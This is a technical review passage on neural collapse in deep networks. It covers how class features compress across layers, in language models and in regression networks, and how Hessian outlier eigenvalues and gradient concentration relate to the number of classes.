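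In their main experiments, He and Su trained small fully connected networks, with 4, 8 or 20 layers and most of them 100 units wide, on 1,000 images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. Across three optimisers, the correlation between the layer number and the logarithm of the fuzziness was between −0.997 and −1.000. However, for each optimiser they tried five or seven learning rates and kept the network that followed the law best, which makes the result less impressive. A correlation near −1 is also weak evidence for the law, since most steadily falling sequences have one. As an example of a network that breaks the law, they trained the first ten layers with the last ten frozen, and then the last ten with the first ten frozen, but its correlation was still −0.971.

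The pattern also appeared in AlexNet and VGG, two convolutional architectures. In small residual networks, it appeared only when He and Su counted each block of layers as one step, and it was less clear in ResNet-18. Without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread, the pattern was often unclear even in networks that trained well. It also appeared in test images, but more roughly.

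Adding layers does not always improve the final separation. On FashionMNIST, the 20-layer networks ended with higher fuzziness than the 8-layer ones. Fuzziness was lowest in networks with 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for FashionMNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10.

The early layers improved first, and the later ones then caught up. Progress from layer to layer became even before the last layer collapsed. In the 20-layer network, this evenness was already clear at epoch 100, with a correlation of −0.996, while the fuzziness of the last-layer features kept falling until after epoch 400.

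He and Su regard nonlinear activations as essential to the law, because a linear map leaves the fuzziness roughly unchanged. But *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves a similar decay for networks with no nonlinearity. The two results are compatible because the second uses a different measure, which divides the within-class scatter by tr(Σ_B). A linear layer can lower this ratio by shrinking features along the directions in which images of the same class differ.

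### Scatter and angles at different depths

In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) measured NC1, NC2 and NC4 separately after each layer. They trained a six-layer fully connected network, VGG11 and ResNet-18 on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the squared loss. In most cases the NC1 ratio fell steadily through the early layers and then levelled off. The angles between class means kept approaching those of a simplex ETF through the last layer. Networks with two other activation functions behaved similarly.

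To measure NC4, they classified each training image by the nearest class mean in a given layer and compared the result with the network's final answer. On MNIST and SVHN, which are easier datasets, the two agreed completely from fairly early layers onwards, so only part of the network was needed to classify the images. On CIFAR-100, the two agreed completely only in the last few layers.

The levelling-off conflicts with He and Su's formula, which predicts that essentially the same ratio falls by a constant proportion at each layer. He and Su used 50 times as much weight decay and far fewer images, and they chose runs by how well they fit the law. These differences could explain the conflict. I would treat equal progress per layer as a pattern that some training set-ups produce, and the general decline with depth as the better-supported finding.

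Parker and colleagues found an exception in CIFAR-100, where training did not noticeably reduce within-class variation and the measurements were noisy. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto later trained fully connected networks of almost the same design on datasets that included CIFAR-100, and found that the ratio fell with depth, and with further training, at every layer. The exception is therefore probably not a general property of the dataset, although they did not test convolutional networks.

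### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) counted the dimensions that the features occupy at each layer. They computed the covariance matrix of the features and counted the singular values above a thousandth of the largest, so a direction counts if its standard deviation is more than about 3 per cent of that in the leading direction. The NC1 ratio cannot be used to count these dimensions because it ignores scatter perpendicular to the span of the class means.

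Masarczyk and colleagues also attached a linear probe to every layer. Each probe is a separate linear classifier trained to predict the labels from that layer's features, and its accuracy indicates how well a linear boundary can separate the classes. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the probes reached almost the network's full accuracy by the seventh layer. The remaining layers added little accuracy, but the rank of the features fell steeply, to about the number of classes. They call the first part of such a network the extractor and the second part the tunnel.

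The table gives the layer at which the tunnel starts, defined as the point where the probe passes 95 or 98 per cent of the network's final accuracy. CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet pictures from the same ten classes.

| Network | Dataset | Start at 95% | Start at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
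| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

Compression thus starts about a third of the way through the plain networks and halfway or later through the ResNets. The boundary depends partly on the threshold used to define it. For ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 95 to 98 per cent shifts the boundary by nine layers.

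Architecture has the largest effect on the starting point. The ResNets also kept a higher rank than the other networks, with a spike at layer 29, near the end of a stage of residual blocks. Removing the skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, eliminated the spike and made probe accuracy level off two layers earlier. The rank remained above that of the VGG networks, so skip connections explain only part of the difference.

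Adding layers lengthened the tunnel but did not change where it started. Fully connected networks of different depths all began compressing at the fourth layer. Widening the layers had a small, inconsistent effect on the starting layer. Making VGG-19 four times wider moved the start from layer 8 to layer 7, but the tunnel started at layer 20 in one ResNet-34 and at layer 24 in another twice as wide.

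Compression tends to start in a later layer when there are more classes. In ResNet-34, the tunnel started at layer 9 with three or five of the CINIC-10 classes and at layer 17 with all ten. In VGG-19, the shifts were only one layer, which is too small to interpret because Masarczyk and colleagues report both layer 8 and layer 9 as the start of the tunnel for VGG-19 on the full CIFAR-100. The number of images seems to matter less. CINIC-10 is several times larger than CIFAR-10, but the tunnel in VGG-19 started at the same layer for both.

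The results for VGG-19 also help explain the plateau Parker and colleagues found. Inside the tunnel, images kept moving towards their class means while the means moved apart. If much of this contraction is perpendicular to the span of the means, it lowers the rank but leaves the NC1 ratio unchanged. Within-class scatter can therefore keep shrinking after the ratio levels off.

### Low rank early in training

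In VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps and stayed there. At 128 images per step, the network had by then trained on less than a fifth of CIFAR-10. Neural collapse develops later, in the terminal phase of training, so it cannot have caused the early low rank.

NC1 implies a rank of at most C − 1, but a low rank does not imply NC1, because images from all ten classes could be mixed in a nine-dimensional space. The early fall in rank may also be partly due to how Masarczyk and colleagues count dimensions. They set their threshold relative to the largest singular value, so rapid growth along one direction lowers the count even if the variation in every other direction stays the same.

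During the rest of training, the weights of the tunnel layers changed much less than those of the extractor. Even so, accuracy fell substantially when the researchers reset the tunnel's weights to their initial values.

The tunnel seems to depend more on the number of classes than on which classes they are. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the extractor and the tunnel after each task. On the first task, the first extractor and its classifier were 92.0 per cent accurate with the first tunnel and 92.5 per cent with the second. When the two tasks had different numbers of classes, the tunnel from the larger task worked for both, but the tunnel from the smaller task did poorly on the larger one.

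This is good evidence that the number of outputs matters, but weaker evidence that the tunnel does not depend on the particular classes. Training on the second task started from the weights learned on the first, so the two tunnels may have been interchangeable because the second stage hardly changed them. Training two networks from independent starting points would be a stricter test.

The extra layers were largely unnecessary for accuracy on these tasks. Shorter versions of VGG-19 performed about as well as the full network unless they had fewer layers than the original extractor. The best features for classifying images from other datasets usually came from the last layer before the tunnel.

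### Why language models do not meet the conditions

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Its last layer is a linear classifier with one class for each token in the vocabulary, so the measurements of neural collapse still apply, but the conditions that favour collapse do not hold.

A language model's vocabulary is much larger than its feature dimension. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 about 128,000. Exact NC1 would limit the features to C − 1 dimensions, but when each token is a class, this limit exceeds the feature dimension. Collapse could therefore occur without making the features low-dimensional.

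One context can also have several correct continuations. In TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, more than half of the text sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and about three-quarters of those continue with a comma. The model computes a single feature vector for the phrase, and this vector belongs to the comma class and to the class of every other token that follows the phrase. For NC1 to hold exactly, the vector would have to equal the mean of each of these classes, but NC2 requires the class means to be different.

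Tokens are also very unevenly distributed. In TinyStories, a token class has about 16,000 examples on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000. Finally, developers usually train language models for only a few passes through the data, and even with longer training the models would not reach zero error, because some contexts are ambiguous.

### What happens as language models grow

In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan trained 230 models on TinyStories, which has 29,233 token classes. The models had 64 to 1,024 feature dimensions and 1 to 12 layers, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, and trained for one, three or ten epochs with either weak or strong weight decay. The properties changed as follows with larger models and longer training:

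| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| NC1 | Measured within-class variation fell, more with width than with depth |
| NC2, lengths | The lengths of the class means became more equal |
| NC2, angles | The average cosine fell to about 0.001, but its relative variation across pairs rose |
| NC3 | Classifier weights did not align with the class means |
| NC4 | The classifier agreed more often with the nearest-mean rule |

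Stronger weight decay made most of these trends more pronounced. The models thus moved towards some parts of neural collapse and not others.

To measure NC1, the researchers took each pair of classes and divided the average within-class variance by the squared distance between the two means, then divided by that squared distance again to give more weight to pairs that are close together. The second division makes the measure depend on scale. Doubling every feature vector leaves the relative scatter unchanged but cuts the measure to a quarter. Since the class means also grew with width and training, some of the reported fall in NC1 may reflect larger features instead of tighter clusters.

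The angles are also hard to interpret because, with many more classes than dimensions, even the best possible arrangement has cosines of nearly the same typical size as random directions. For C unit vectors in d dimensions, with C larger than d, the average squared cosine between pairs is at least (C − d)/(d(C − 1)). For 29,233 classes in 1,024 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine is therefore at least 0.0307, compared with 0.0313 for independent random directions.

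*Linguistic Collapse* therefore also tests whether the class means spread evenly over a sphere, using a measure that is especially sensitive to pairs that are close together. This evenness improved more consistently with scale than the angles did, and it tracked the loss on held-out text more closely.

Larger and longer-trained models are expected to have lower loss whether or not collapse helps. To remove this confound, Wu and Papyan compared 21 two-layer models that differed only in the order of the training data. Differences in evenness and in NC4 each accounted for about 49 per cent of the variance in held-out loss, NC3 for 32 per cent, and NC1 for 19 per cent, with a p-value of 0.0485 for NC1. Because they tested seven properties, a p-value this close to 0.05 is weak evidence. The stronger correlations would remain significant after correcting for seven tests, but they come from one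 small architecture trained for a single epoch, and they do not show that collapse lowers the loss.

The decline with depth may not hold in language models either. He and Su fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to label sentences as positive or negative, with 500 examples of each. The law of data separation did not appear, even though the task has only two classes of equal size. They suggest that BERT's layers build features of individual tokens, whereas the measurement was of whole sentences.

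### Regression

A regression network predicts continuous numbers, so it has no class means, but its outputs can still limit the dimension of its features. A 2024 study by Andriopoulos and colleagues found that the last-layer features of such networks become low-rank and lie in the subspace spanned by the rows of the last layer's weight matrix. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) builds on that study.

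Rangamani and Unal looked for the same pattern in earlier layers. For a task with t target numbers, they measured the share of the features' variance outside the leading t directions. They also checked whether the features matched the structure of the targets, whether the next layer's weights acted on the same subspace, and whether a linear map could predict the targets from that layer.

The tasks included controlling simulated robots, predicting a car's speed and steering angle from images, and estimating age from photographs of faces. In every case, several layers near the output met all four conditions. The image tasks are more informative, because the robot tasks had only 8 or 11 input numbers. Age estimation has a single target, and in a ResNet-34 trained on it, almost all the feature variance in the collapsed layers lay along one direction.

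Two further tasks had fewer independent targets than total targets. The first was to predict four measurements of the running time of the same GPU code. These measurements are so strongly correlated that they amount to one number, and the features collapsed to about one dimension. For the second, Rangamani and Unal generated ten targets that varied in only two independent ways, and the features collapsed to two dimensions.

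### The number of independent outputs

These results suggest that, in general, the dimension of collapsed features equals the number of independent ways in which the targets vary. If the network fits every target exactly, the linear last layer guarantees only that the dimension is no smaller than this number. In that case, y = Wh + b for each example, and subtracting the averages gives Y = WH, where the columns of Y and H are the centred targets and features. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor, so the rank of H must be at least the rank of Y.

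In classification with the squared loss, the entries of every target vector sum to one, so the centred targets span C − 1 dimensions. The rank of Y is about one for the four running times and two for the ten generated targets.

The other half of the rule, that the features have no additional dimensions, does not follow from a good fit, because varying the features in directions that W maps to zero does not change the predictions. Rangamani and Unal tested this by training a ResNet-18 on the driving task with four levels of weight decay. The networks with little or no weight decay also reached low training and test loss, but a large share of their feature variance lay outside the leading directions. Only the highest level, 0.005, produced collapse. In a separate experiment on generated data, too much weight decay caused collapse but made the predictions worse.

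For cross-entropy, even the lower limit disappears, because the network only has to give the correct class the highest score, and two dimensions are enough for any number of classes. If ten class means are evenly spaced around a circle and each classifier vector equals its class mean, every class receives the highest score at its own mean, so a ten-class network trained with cross-entropy could classify perfectly with two-dimensional features. Correct classification doesn't require nine dimensions, so the tendency of such networks towards nine must come from the way training lowers the loss.

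The regression tasks with correlated targets support the rule most clearly, because they distinguish one dimension from four and two from ten. The tunnel measurements are consistent with the rule in fully connected and VGG networks, but a rank of about ten is too imprecise to distinguish C − 1 from C. They fit less well in ResNets, where the rank stayed higher. The rule covers only the directions with most of the variance, since finer structure, such as the subclusters of merged CIFAR-10 classes, can survive in the other directions.

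Language models are the largest gap in the evidence. They can have more independent outputs than their features have dimensions, and the rule then predicts only that the features may fill all the available dimensions. *Linguistic Collapse* measures scatter, lengths and angles, but not the number of dimensions the features occupy.

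## Measurements of loss curvature and gradients

The number of independent outputs roughly sets the dimension of collapsed features, and it also roughly matches the number of large eigenvalues of the loss Hessian. Four years before neural collapse was named, researchers found about C such eigenvalues in trained classifiers with C classes. This count does not follow from last-layer features alone, so the evidence for it comes from separate experiments.

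### Outliers in small networks

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed every eigenvalue of the Hessian for networks small enough to allow it. Their simplest dataset was two clouds of points in the plane, one per class, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). They trained networks with 18 to 434 parameters to separate the clouds. After training, the Hessian had two large eigenvalues, and the rest clustered around zero. Larger networks had more eigenvalues near zero but still only two large ones, and the squared loss gave the same pattern as cross-entropy.

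The two large eigenvalues depended on the data. Spreading the clouds of data out until they overlapped increased both eigenvalues by more than differences in random initialisation could explain, judging by over 5,000 runs.

Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, tested whether the number of outlier eigenvalues of the Hessian follows the number of classes. They generated between 2 and 50 clusters of points in 100 dimensions, gave each cluster its own label, and trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 units and 4,022 to 5,510 parameters in total. The table gives the number of outliers in their ReLU networks, using a cutoff that they chose by looking for a bend in the sorted eigenvalues.

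| Clusters | Gradient descent | SGD | SGD, wider clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 9 |
| 20 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| 50 | 49 | 49 | 49 |

Thirteen of the 15 counts are within one of the number of clusters. But the cutoffs were chosen by eye, so expectations could have influenced the counts. An automatic rule that cuts at the largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues came within one in 11 of the 15 cases and found only two or four outliers in the rest. The pattern did not hold in networks that used tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function. In those networks, the largest gap came after two or three eigenvalues, even with 20 clusters, and the bend was too unclear to give a count.

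Each cluster had its own label, so these experiments can't show whether the outliers follow the labels or the natural groups in the data. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, separated the two by relabelling MNIST digits as odd or even. The images still formed ten natural groups, but the Hessian had only two large eigenvalues. When they shuffled the ten original labels at random among the images, the Hessian had ten large eigenvalues, so the outliers follow the labels. After Yang and colleagues merged CIFAR-10 classes in pairs, the features kept traces of the original classes, but any similar traces in these MNIST networks added too little curvature to produce more outliers.

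### Full-size networks

The Hessian of a network with 28 million parameters has almost 800 trillion entries, too many to store. Papyan estimated the spectra of such Hessians with the Lanczos algorithm, which needs only the products of the Hessian with a series of vectors, and these can be computed without building the matrix. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018), Papyan reports a bulk of eigenvalues around zero and about C outliers for VGG11, a network of this size, on several image datasets. The pattern appeared in the Hessians of both the training loss and the test loss.

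Papyan computed the top C eigenvalues separately from the rest, which could make the break after them look sharper than it is, but the outliers also appeared in plots made without this step. The break is harder to locate with more classes. Gur-Ari and colleagues averaged the spectra of 200 small networks trained on CIFAR-100 and found that eigenvalues were sparse around the 100th, but could not determine exactly where the break was.

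### The Fisher part and the residual

To explain the outliers, Papyan split the Hessian into two parts. For one example, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the C scores with respect to the parameters, p the vector of class probabilities, and y the vector with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The chain rule gives the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss as

Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σ_{c′} (p_{c′} − y_{c′}) ∇²f_{c′}

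where f_{c′} is the score of class c′. Averaging the first term over all examples gives a matrix G, which for this loss equals the Fisher information matrix of statistics. It is the curvature that the loss would have if the scores changed linearly with the parameters. Averaging the second term gives a residual E, which comes from the curvature of the scores themselves.

Sagun and colleagues argued in 2017 that E should become negligible late in training, because the errors p − y get smaller and their effects should average out if they are unrelated to the curvature of the scores. Papyan found that E was never negligible and was sometimes larger than G. One reason is that E and G shrink together under cross-entropy. If the correct class has probability 1 − ε, then both the errors and the entries of diag(p) − ppᵀ are of order ε.

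The two parts, G and E, nevertheless account for different features of the spectrum. In VGG11 trained on MNIST, Papyan found that removing G eliminated the outliers, while removing E shrank the bulk and left the outliers in nearly the same places.

### Gradients for hypothetical labels

G has about C outliers because of a structure that becomes visible when it is written in terms of gradients. Let g_{i,c,c′} be the gradient that example i of class c would produce if its label were c′. Papyan calls these extended gradients. Since diag(p) − ppᵀ is the average of (p − y_{c′})(p − y_{c′})ᵀ over all labels c′, weighted by their probabilities,

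G = average over i and c of Σ_{c′} p_{i,c,c′} g_{i,c,c′} g_{i,c,c′}ᵀ

Suppose a network assigns a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for ship. With the correct label, the gradient of the loss with respect to the three scores is (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02). With the label "dog" it would be (0.90, −0.92, 0.02), which is much longer. Multiplying the squared length of each gradient by the probability of its label gives 0.015 for cat, 0.133 for dog and 0.036 for ship. The two wrong labels contribute 92 per cent of the total, although their combined probability is only 0.10.

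Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, points out that G is a second-moment matrix and not a covariance matrix, because its formula does not subtract the mean. If the gradients share a large average, that average appears as a large eigenvalue. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, therefore averages the extended gradients in stages. Averaging over the examples of true class c with hypothetical label c′ gives a cross-class mean. Averaging the cross-class means over all the wrong labels c′ gives the class mean for c, and averaging the class means gives the global mean. Each stage accounts for one group of eigenvalues:

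| Part of G | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| Global mean | One top outlier |
| Spread of class means around the global mean | C − 1 further outliers |
| Spread of cross-class means around their class mean | A "mini-bulk" of about C(C − 1) |
| Spread of examples around their cross-class mean | The main bulk |

An example shows why one outlier can exceed the others. Suppose the ten class means have length one and every pair has a cosine of 0.2. The average of their outer products then has one eigenvalue of 0.28, along the global mean, and nine eigenvalues of 0.08. If the cosine were zero, all ten would equal 0.1. If the means summed to zero, as in a simplex ETF, the top outlier would disappear, leaving C − 1 = 9 outliers.

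To test this account, Papyan trained three architectures on three ten-class datasets, each at 20 different sizes. For each combination, Papyan tried 100 learning rates and kept the one with the lowest test error, for a total of 18,000 training runs. The class means alone closely predicted the top C eigenvalues of G.

The grouping by true class develops during training. In two ImageNet networks, the cross-class means first clustered by hypothetical label, so gradients computed with the label "dog" were similar whatever the image showed. They regrouped by true class around epoch 10 of 350 in one network and epoch 18 of 350 in the other.

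### Knocking out one part at a time

Papyan checked which part of G produces which eigenvalues by removing the parts one at a time and seeing what disappeared from the spectrum. One version of this "knockout" subtracts a matrix B from the full matrix A. The other removes from A every direction that B spans, by computing (I − BB⁺)A(I − BB⁺). Suppose A has eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.9 along three axes, and B has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 9 along the first. Subtraction leaves 1, 1 and 0.9, so the outlier joins the bulk, while projection leaves 0, 1 and 0.9.

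Papyan applied the procedure to VGG11 trained on 136 CIFAR-10 images per class, and plotted the logarithms of the eigenvalues because the mini-bulk is hard to see otherwise. Removing the class means eliminated the C outliers, removing the spread of the cross-class means eliminated the mini-bulk, and removing the spread of individual examples eliminated the main bulk.

In this network, the mini-bulk lay below the main bulk, whereas Papyan's general scheme places it between the main bulk and the outliers. The two bulks moved apart with more training and merged with more data. The mini-bulk is a feature of G but not clearly one of the whole Hessian, where Papyan accounts for only the outliers and the bulk.

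Papyan's knockout result is informative because the class means are defined by the labels, without reference to the eigenvectors. Projecting out the ten leading eigenvectors would be uninformative, since this eliminates the ten largest eigenvalues of any matrix. The knockout locates the outliers but does not explain how they arise, or why training makes the class means large compared with the scatter around them.

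The features may partly explain the outliers. In a fully connected layer, each extended gradient is a product of the features entering the layer and the error signal passed back to it. Papyan found that the class mean of the gradients is approximately the product of the class means of these two factors. This approximation connects feature means to curvature in every layer, but it is an empirical finding, and deriving the outliers from neural collapse requires further assumptions.

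Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (a title reused from the 2016 paper), objects that such decompositions describe the spectrum after the fact, and explains the outliers by symmetry instead. For data from C Gaussian clusters with random centres, the analysis first replaces the centres with a nearby perpendicular set. The symmetry of this set forces C − 1 eigenvalues to be equal. Moving the centres back breaks the symmetry and splits the shared eigenvalue into C − 1 separate outliers.

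Arjevani also shows that the number of outliers does not always match the number of outputs. In a regression task where the network computes the sum of the positive parts of its d random inputs, there is a single output, but the number of outliers grows in proportion to d. However, the last-layer features at the solutions Arjevani analyses generally vary in d directions too, so this is not a case of collapsed features with many outliers.

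### The count for ten classes

For C = 10 classes, Papyan's general scheme has one top outlier, nine further outliers and a mini-bulk of C(C − 1) = 90 eigenvalues, or 100 in all. But in the measured spectra, Papyan assigns C² − 2C = 80 eigenvalues to the mini-bulk, which the algebra supports.

There are 100 cross-class means, ten for each true class, and nine of each ten belong to wrong labels. The average of those nine is the class mean, and the ten class means produce the 1 + 9 outliers. Within each class, the nine deviations from the class mean have a weighted sum of zero, so they span at most eight directions, or at most 80 across the ten classes.

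The ten means for correct labels add no new directions. For any example, the extended gradients weighted by their probabilities sum to zero, as the three gradients for the cat photograph do. The mean for the correct label is therefore a negative multiple of the class mean, which averages over the wrong labels. The cross-class means span at most 10 + 80 = 90 directions.

This identity also suggests that most of the training gradient should lie in the top subspace when the class means span that subspace and the network gives the correct labels probabilities near one. The training gradient averages the gradients for the correct labels, and at those probabilities the average is close to a weighted sum of the C class means. The prediction may not hold if the contributions of the classes nearly cancel.

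### The gradient and the top subspace

Gur-Ari and colleagues measured how much of the gradient lies in the top subspace, the span of the Hessian's C leading eigenvectors. They trained three networks with SGD: a fully connected one with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At points during training, they computed the gradient g and the Hessian over the whole training set. With g_top for the part of g in the top subspace, they measured

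f_top = ‖g_top‖²/‖g‖²

The leading eigenvectors' share of the gradient's squared length started small and rose close to 1 early in training in all three networks. In the MNIST network, the 20 leading eigenvectors accounted for 20 per cent of the squared length before training. After 50 steps, the first ten accounted for 93 per cent and the next ten for 1 per cent. The gradient was spread over several of the leading eigenvectors.

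Fifty steps of 64 images cover about 5 per cent of MNIST, so the concentration appears too early for neural collapse to have caused it. The same is true of the early fall in rank in VGG-19.

The top subspace also stabilized early. To compare it at two times, Gur-Ari and colleagues took each of the C leading eigenvectors at the later time, computed the fraction of its squared length inside the earlier subspace, and averaged these fractions. After about 100 steps, this overlap stayed substantial over long stretches of training, even though individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within the subspace. In the MNIST network, which has 89,610 parameters, two random ten-dimensional subspaces would have an overlap of only about 0.0001. The overlap for the next ten eigenvectors decayed quickly.

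The researchers repeated the comparison for subspaces of different sizes. In both the fully connected network and ResNet-18, the average overlap was roughly constant up to nine dimensions (C − 1) and fell steadily from ten onwards. This change is sharper than any in the eigenvalues, which did not clearly distinguish C − 1 from C.

The top subspace involves weights from earlier layers as well as the last. In the MNIST network, the leading eigenvector had its largest entries in the last layer, but these were only about four times as large as typical entries in the first hidden layer. The first layer has 78,400 weights and the last has 1,000, so most of the eigenvector's squared length could lie in the first layer. An explanation based only on the last layer would therefore miss much of the pattern.

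### Overlap between the gradient and its Hessian product

Computing the leading eigenvectors is expensive, so for a wider range of networks Gur-Ari and colleagues used a cheaper measure, the cosine between g and Hg, where H is the Hessian:

overlap = gᵀHg/(‖g‖ ‖Hg‖)

Multiplying by H stretches the components of g along sharply curved directions and nearly eliminates those along flat ones. The overlap is therefore close to 1 when the gradient lies in directions of similar, high curvature. If the bulk were exactly flat, f_top would be at least the square of the overlap. The table gives averages over the last 1,000 training steps and this approximate lower limit. The fully connected network is the one described above.

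| Dataset | Network or change | Overlap | Lower limit on f_top |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softmax regression, no hidden layer | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | Fully connected, smooth activation | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | Fully connected, learning rate 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | Fully connected, batches of 256 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| MNIST | Fully connected, random labels | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, random labels | 0.86 | 0.74 |
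| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, with dropout, batch normalisation and an extra layer | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, trained with Adam | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Noisy sine curve | Fully connected, regression | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The lower overlaps for random labels and for the Adam optimiser could mean that more of the gradient lies in the bulk, or that the gradient is spread over top eigenvectors with unequal eigenvalues. The measure cannot distinguish between the two. For example, a gradient spread evenly over ten top eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1, 2, ..., 10 has an overlap of only 0.89, even though it lies entirely in the top subspace.

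Softmax regression has no hidden layer, so its features are the input pixels, which training cannot change. These features cannot collapse, yet the gradient still had an overlap of 0.96. Collapsed features are therefore not necessary for the gradient to concentrate in sharply curved directions, although they could contribute to the effect in deep networks.

### A two-class model

Gur-Ari and colleagues also give an example simple enough to solve. It is softmax regression with two classes, in which every example of class 1 sits at the point μ₁ and every example of class 2 at μ₂. These points are perpendicular unit vectors in d dimensions. The scores of an input x are θ₁·x and θ₂·x, so the model has 2d parameters. Its loss is

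L = ½ log(1 + e^(−u₁)) + ½ log(1 + e^(−u₂))

where u₁ = (θ₁ − θ₂)·μ₁ and u₂ = (θ₂ − θ₁)·μ₂ are the margins by which the correct score exceeds the wrong one. The parameters affect the loss only through these two numbers, and the other 2d − 2 directions are exactly flat. The Hessian therefore has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, and the gradient always lies in their two-dimensional subspace.

Late in training, the margins are large and each term of the loss is about ½e^(−u). For very small steps, the first margin then follows

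du₁/dt = ηe^(−u₁), so u₁ = log(ηt + c₁)

where the constant c₁ depends on the starting point. The second margin behaves in the same way. The gradient with respect to θ₁ approaches (μ₂ − μ₁)/(2ηt), and the gradient with respect to θ₂ is its negative. Both nonzero eigenvalues approach 1/(ηt), and so does the loss. At ηt = 100, for example, the margins are about 4.6, and the loss and both curvatures are about 0.01. The gradient shrinks, but the subspace containing it never moves.

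Giving each class a bias makes the two eigenvalues unequal, and the gradient aligns with the eigenvector of the smaller one. When both classes fit equally well, their contributions to the bias gradient cancel, but their contributions to the curvature add. The curvature along the direction that includes the biases is then three times that along the other direction, but the gradient has no component along it.

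The researchers also ran simulations in 1,000 dimensions with a little noise around each class point. The noise produced small nonzero eigenvalues in the bulk, but the gradient still moved into the top subspace.

With ten classes and no noise, the loss depends on C(C − 1) = 90 directions, which is also the number of cross-class means. If the class points are perpendicular and the model gives the correct class a probability of 1 − ε, with ε shared evenly among the other nine, each class contributes one eigenvalue proportional to 10ε/9 and eight proportional to ε/9. This gives ten large eigenvalues and 80 that are a tenth as large, so even a model with fixed inputs can have both outliers and a mini-bulk.

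Adding biases to this model gives C − 1 large eigenvalues and one smaller one. This fits the kink at C − 1 but not Papyan's scheme, in which one eigenvalue is larger than the other C − 1. A single linear layer thus reproduces the approximate number of outliers but not the full pattern of their sizes.

### A large gradient component and progress

Gur-Ari and colleagues suggest from these measurements that learning may happen mostly in the top subspace. A step of −ηg lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², so if 95 per cent of the gradient's squared length lies in the top subspace, 95 per cent of the decrease should come from there. This estimate assumes the loss is linear over the step, which is least accurate in the directions of highest curvature.

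Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ and gradient component a, a quadratic approximation gives a change in the loss of

−ηa²(1 − ηλ/2)

When λ = 2/η, the step crosses the valley and lands at the same height on the other side, so the loss does not fall. For example, suppose the gradient has length one and the learning rate is 0.1. If 99 per cent of the gradient's squared length lies along a direction with λ = 20 and the rest along nearly flat directions, a linear estimate predicts a decrease of 0.1. The actual decrease is 0.001, all of it from the flat directions. If λ were 2 instead, the loss would fall by about 0.09, almost all of it from the sharp direction. Because f_top is 0.99 in both cases, we cannot tell from it which directions lower the loss.

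The concentration of the gradient also needs its own explanation. In the same approximation, each step multiplies the gradient component along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ. When ηλ is between 0 and 1, the sharp components shrink fastest, so the gradient should eventually lie in the bulk. Gur-Ari and colleagues reply that the bulk of their toy model is exactly flat, so it contains no gradient, and that the approximation may fail over many steps. The first reply does not apply to real networks, whose bulk has some curvature.

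Noise in SGD could maintain the sharp components, as in the earlier two-parameter example. This is consistent with a 2017 experiment by Sagun and colleagues, who trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with batches of 1,000 images, then continued with batches of 32 at the same learning rate. The loss jumped at the switch and later fell, and accuracy ended about one percentage point higher. There was no loss barrier along the straight line between the two end points. They attribute the jump to noise along the directions with large eigenvalues, although they did not measure the direction of the movement. If they are right, a large gradient along those directions may mostly undo the latest displacement.

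A more direct test is to update the parameters using only g_top. Gur-Ari and colleagues proposed this test but left it to later projection experiments, warning that such updates might change the spectrum or make the top subspace start moving again.

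## Theory of where training ends

Most theoretical work on neural collapse is about whether the parameters with the lowest possible loss are collapsed. This is very hard to determine for a real network because the features depend on the images through millions of shared weights. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, avoided this difficulty by leaving out everything before the last layer. Their unconstrained features model treats the feature vectors as free variables that training adjusts directly, together with the last layer's weights. The justification is that a large enough network can map its training images to almost any points in feature space.

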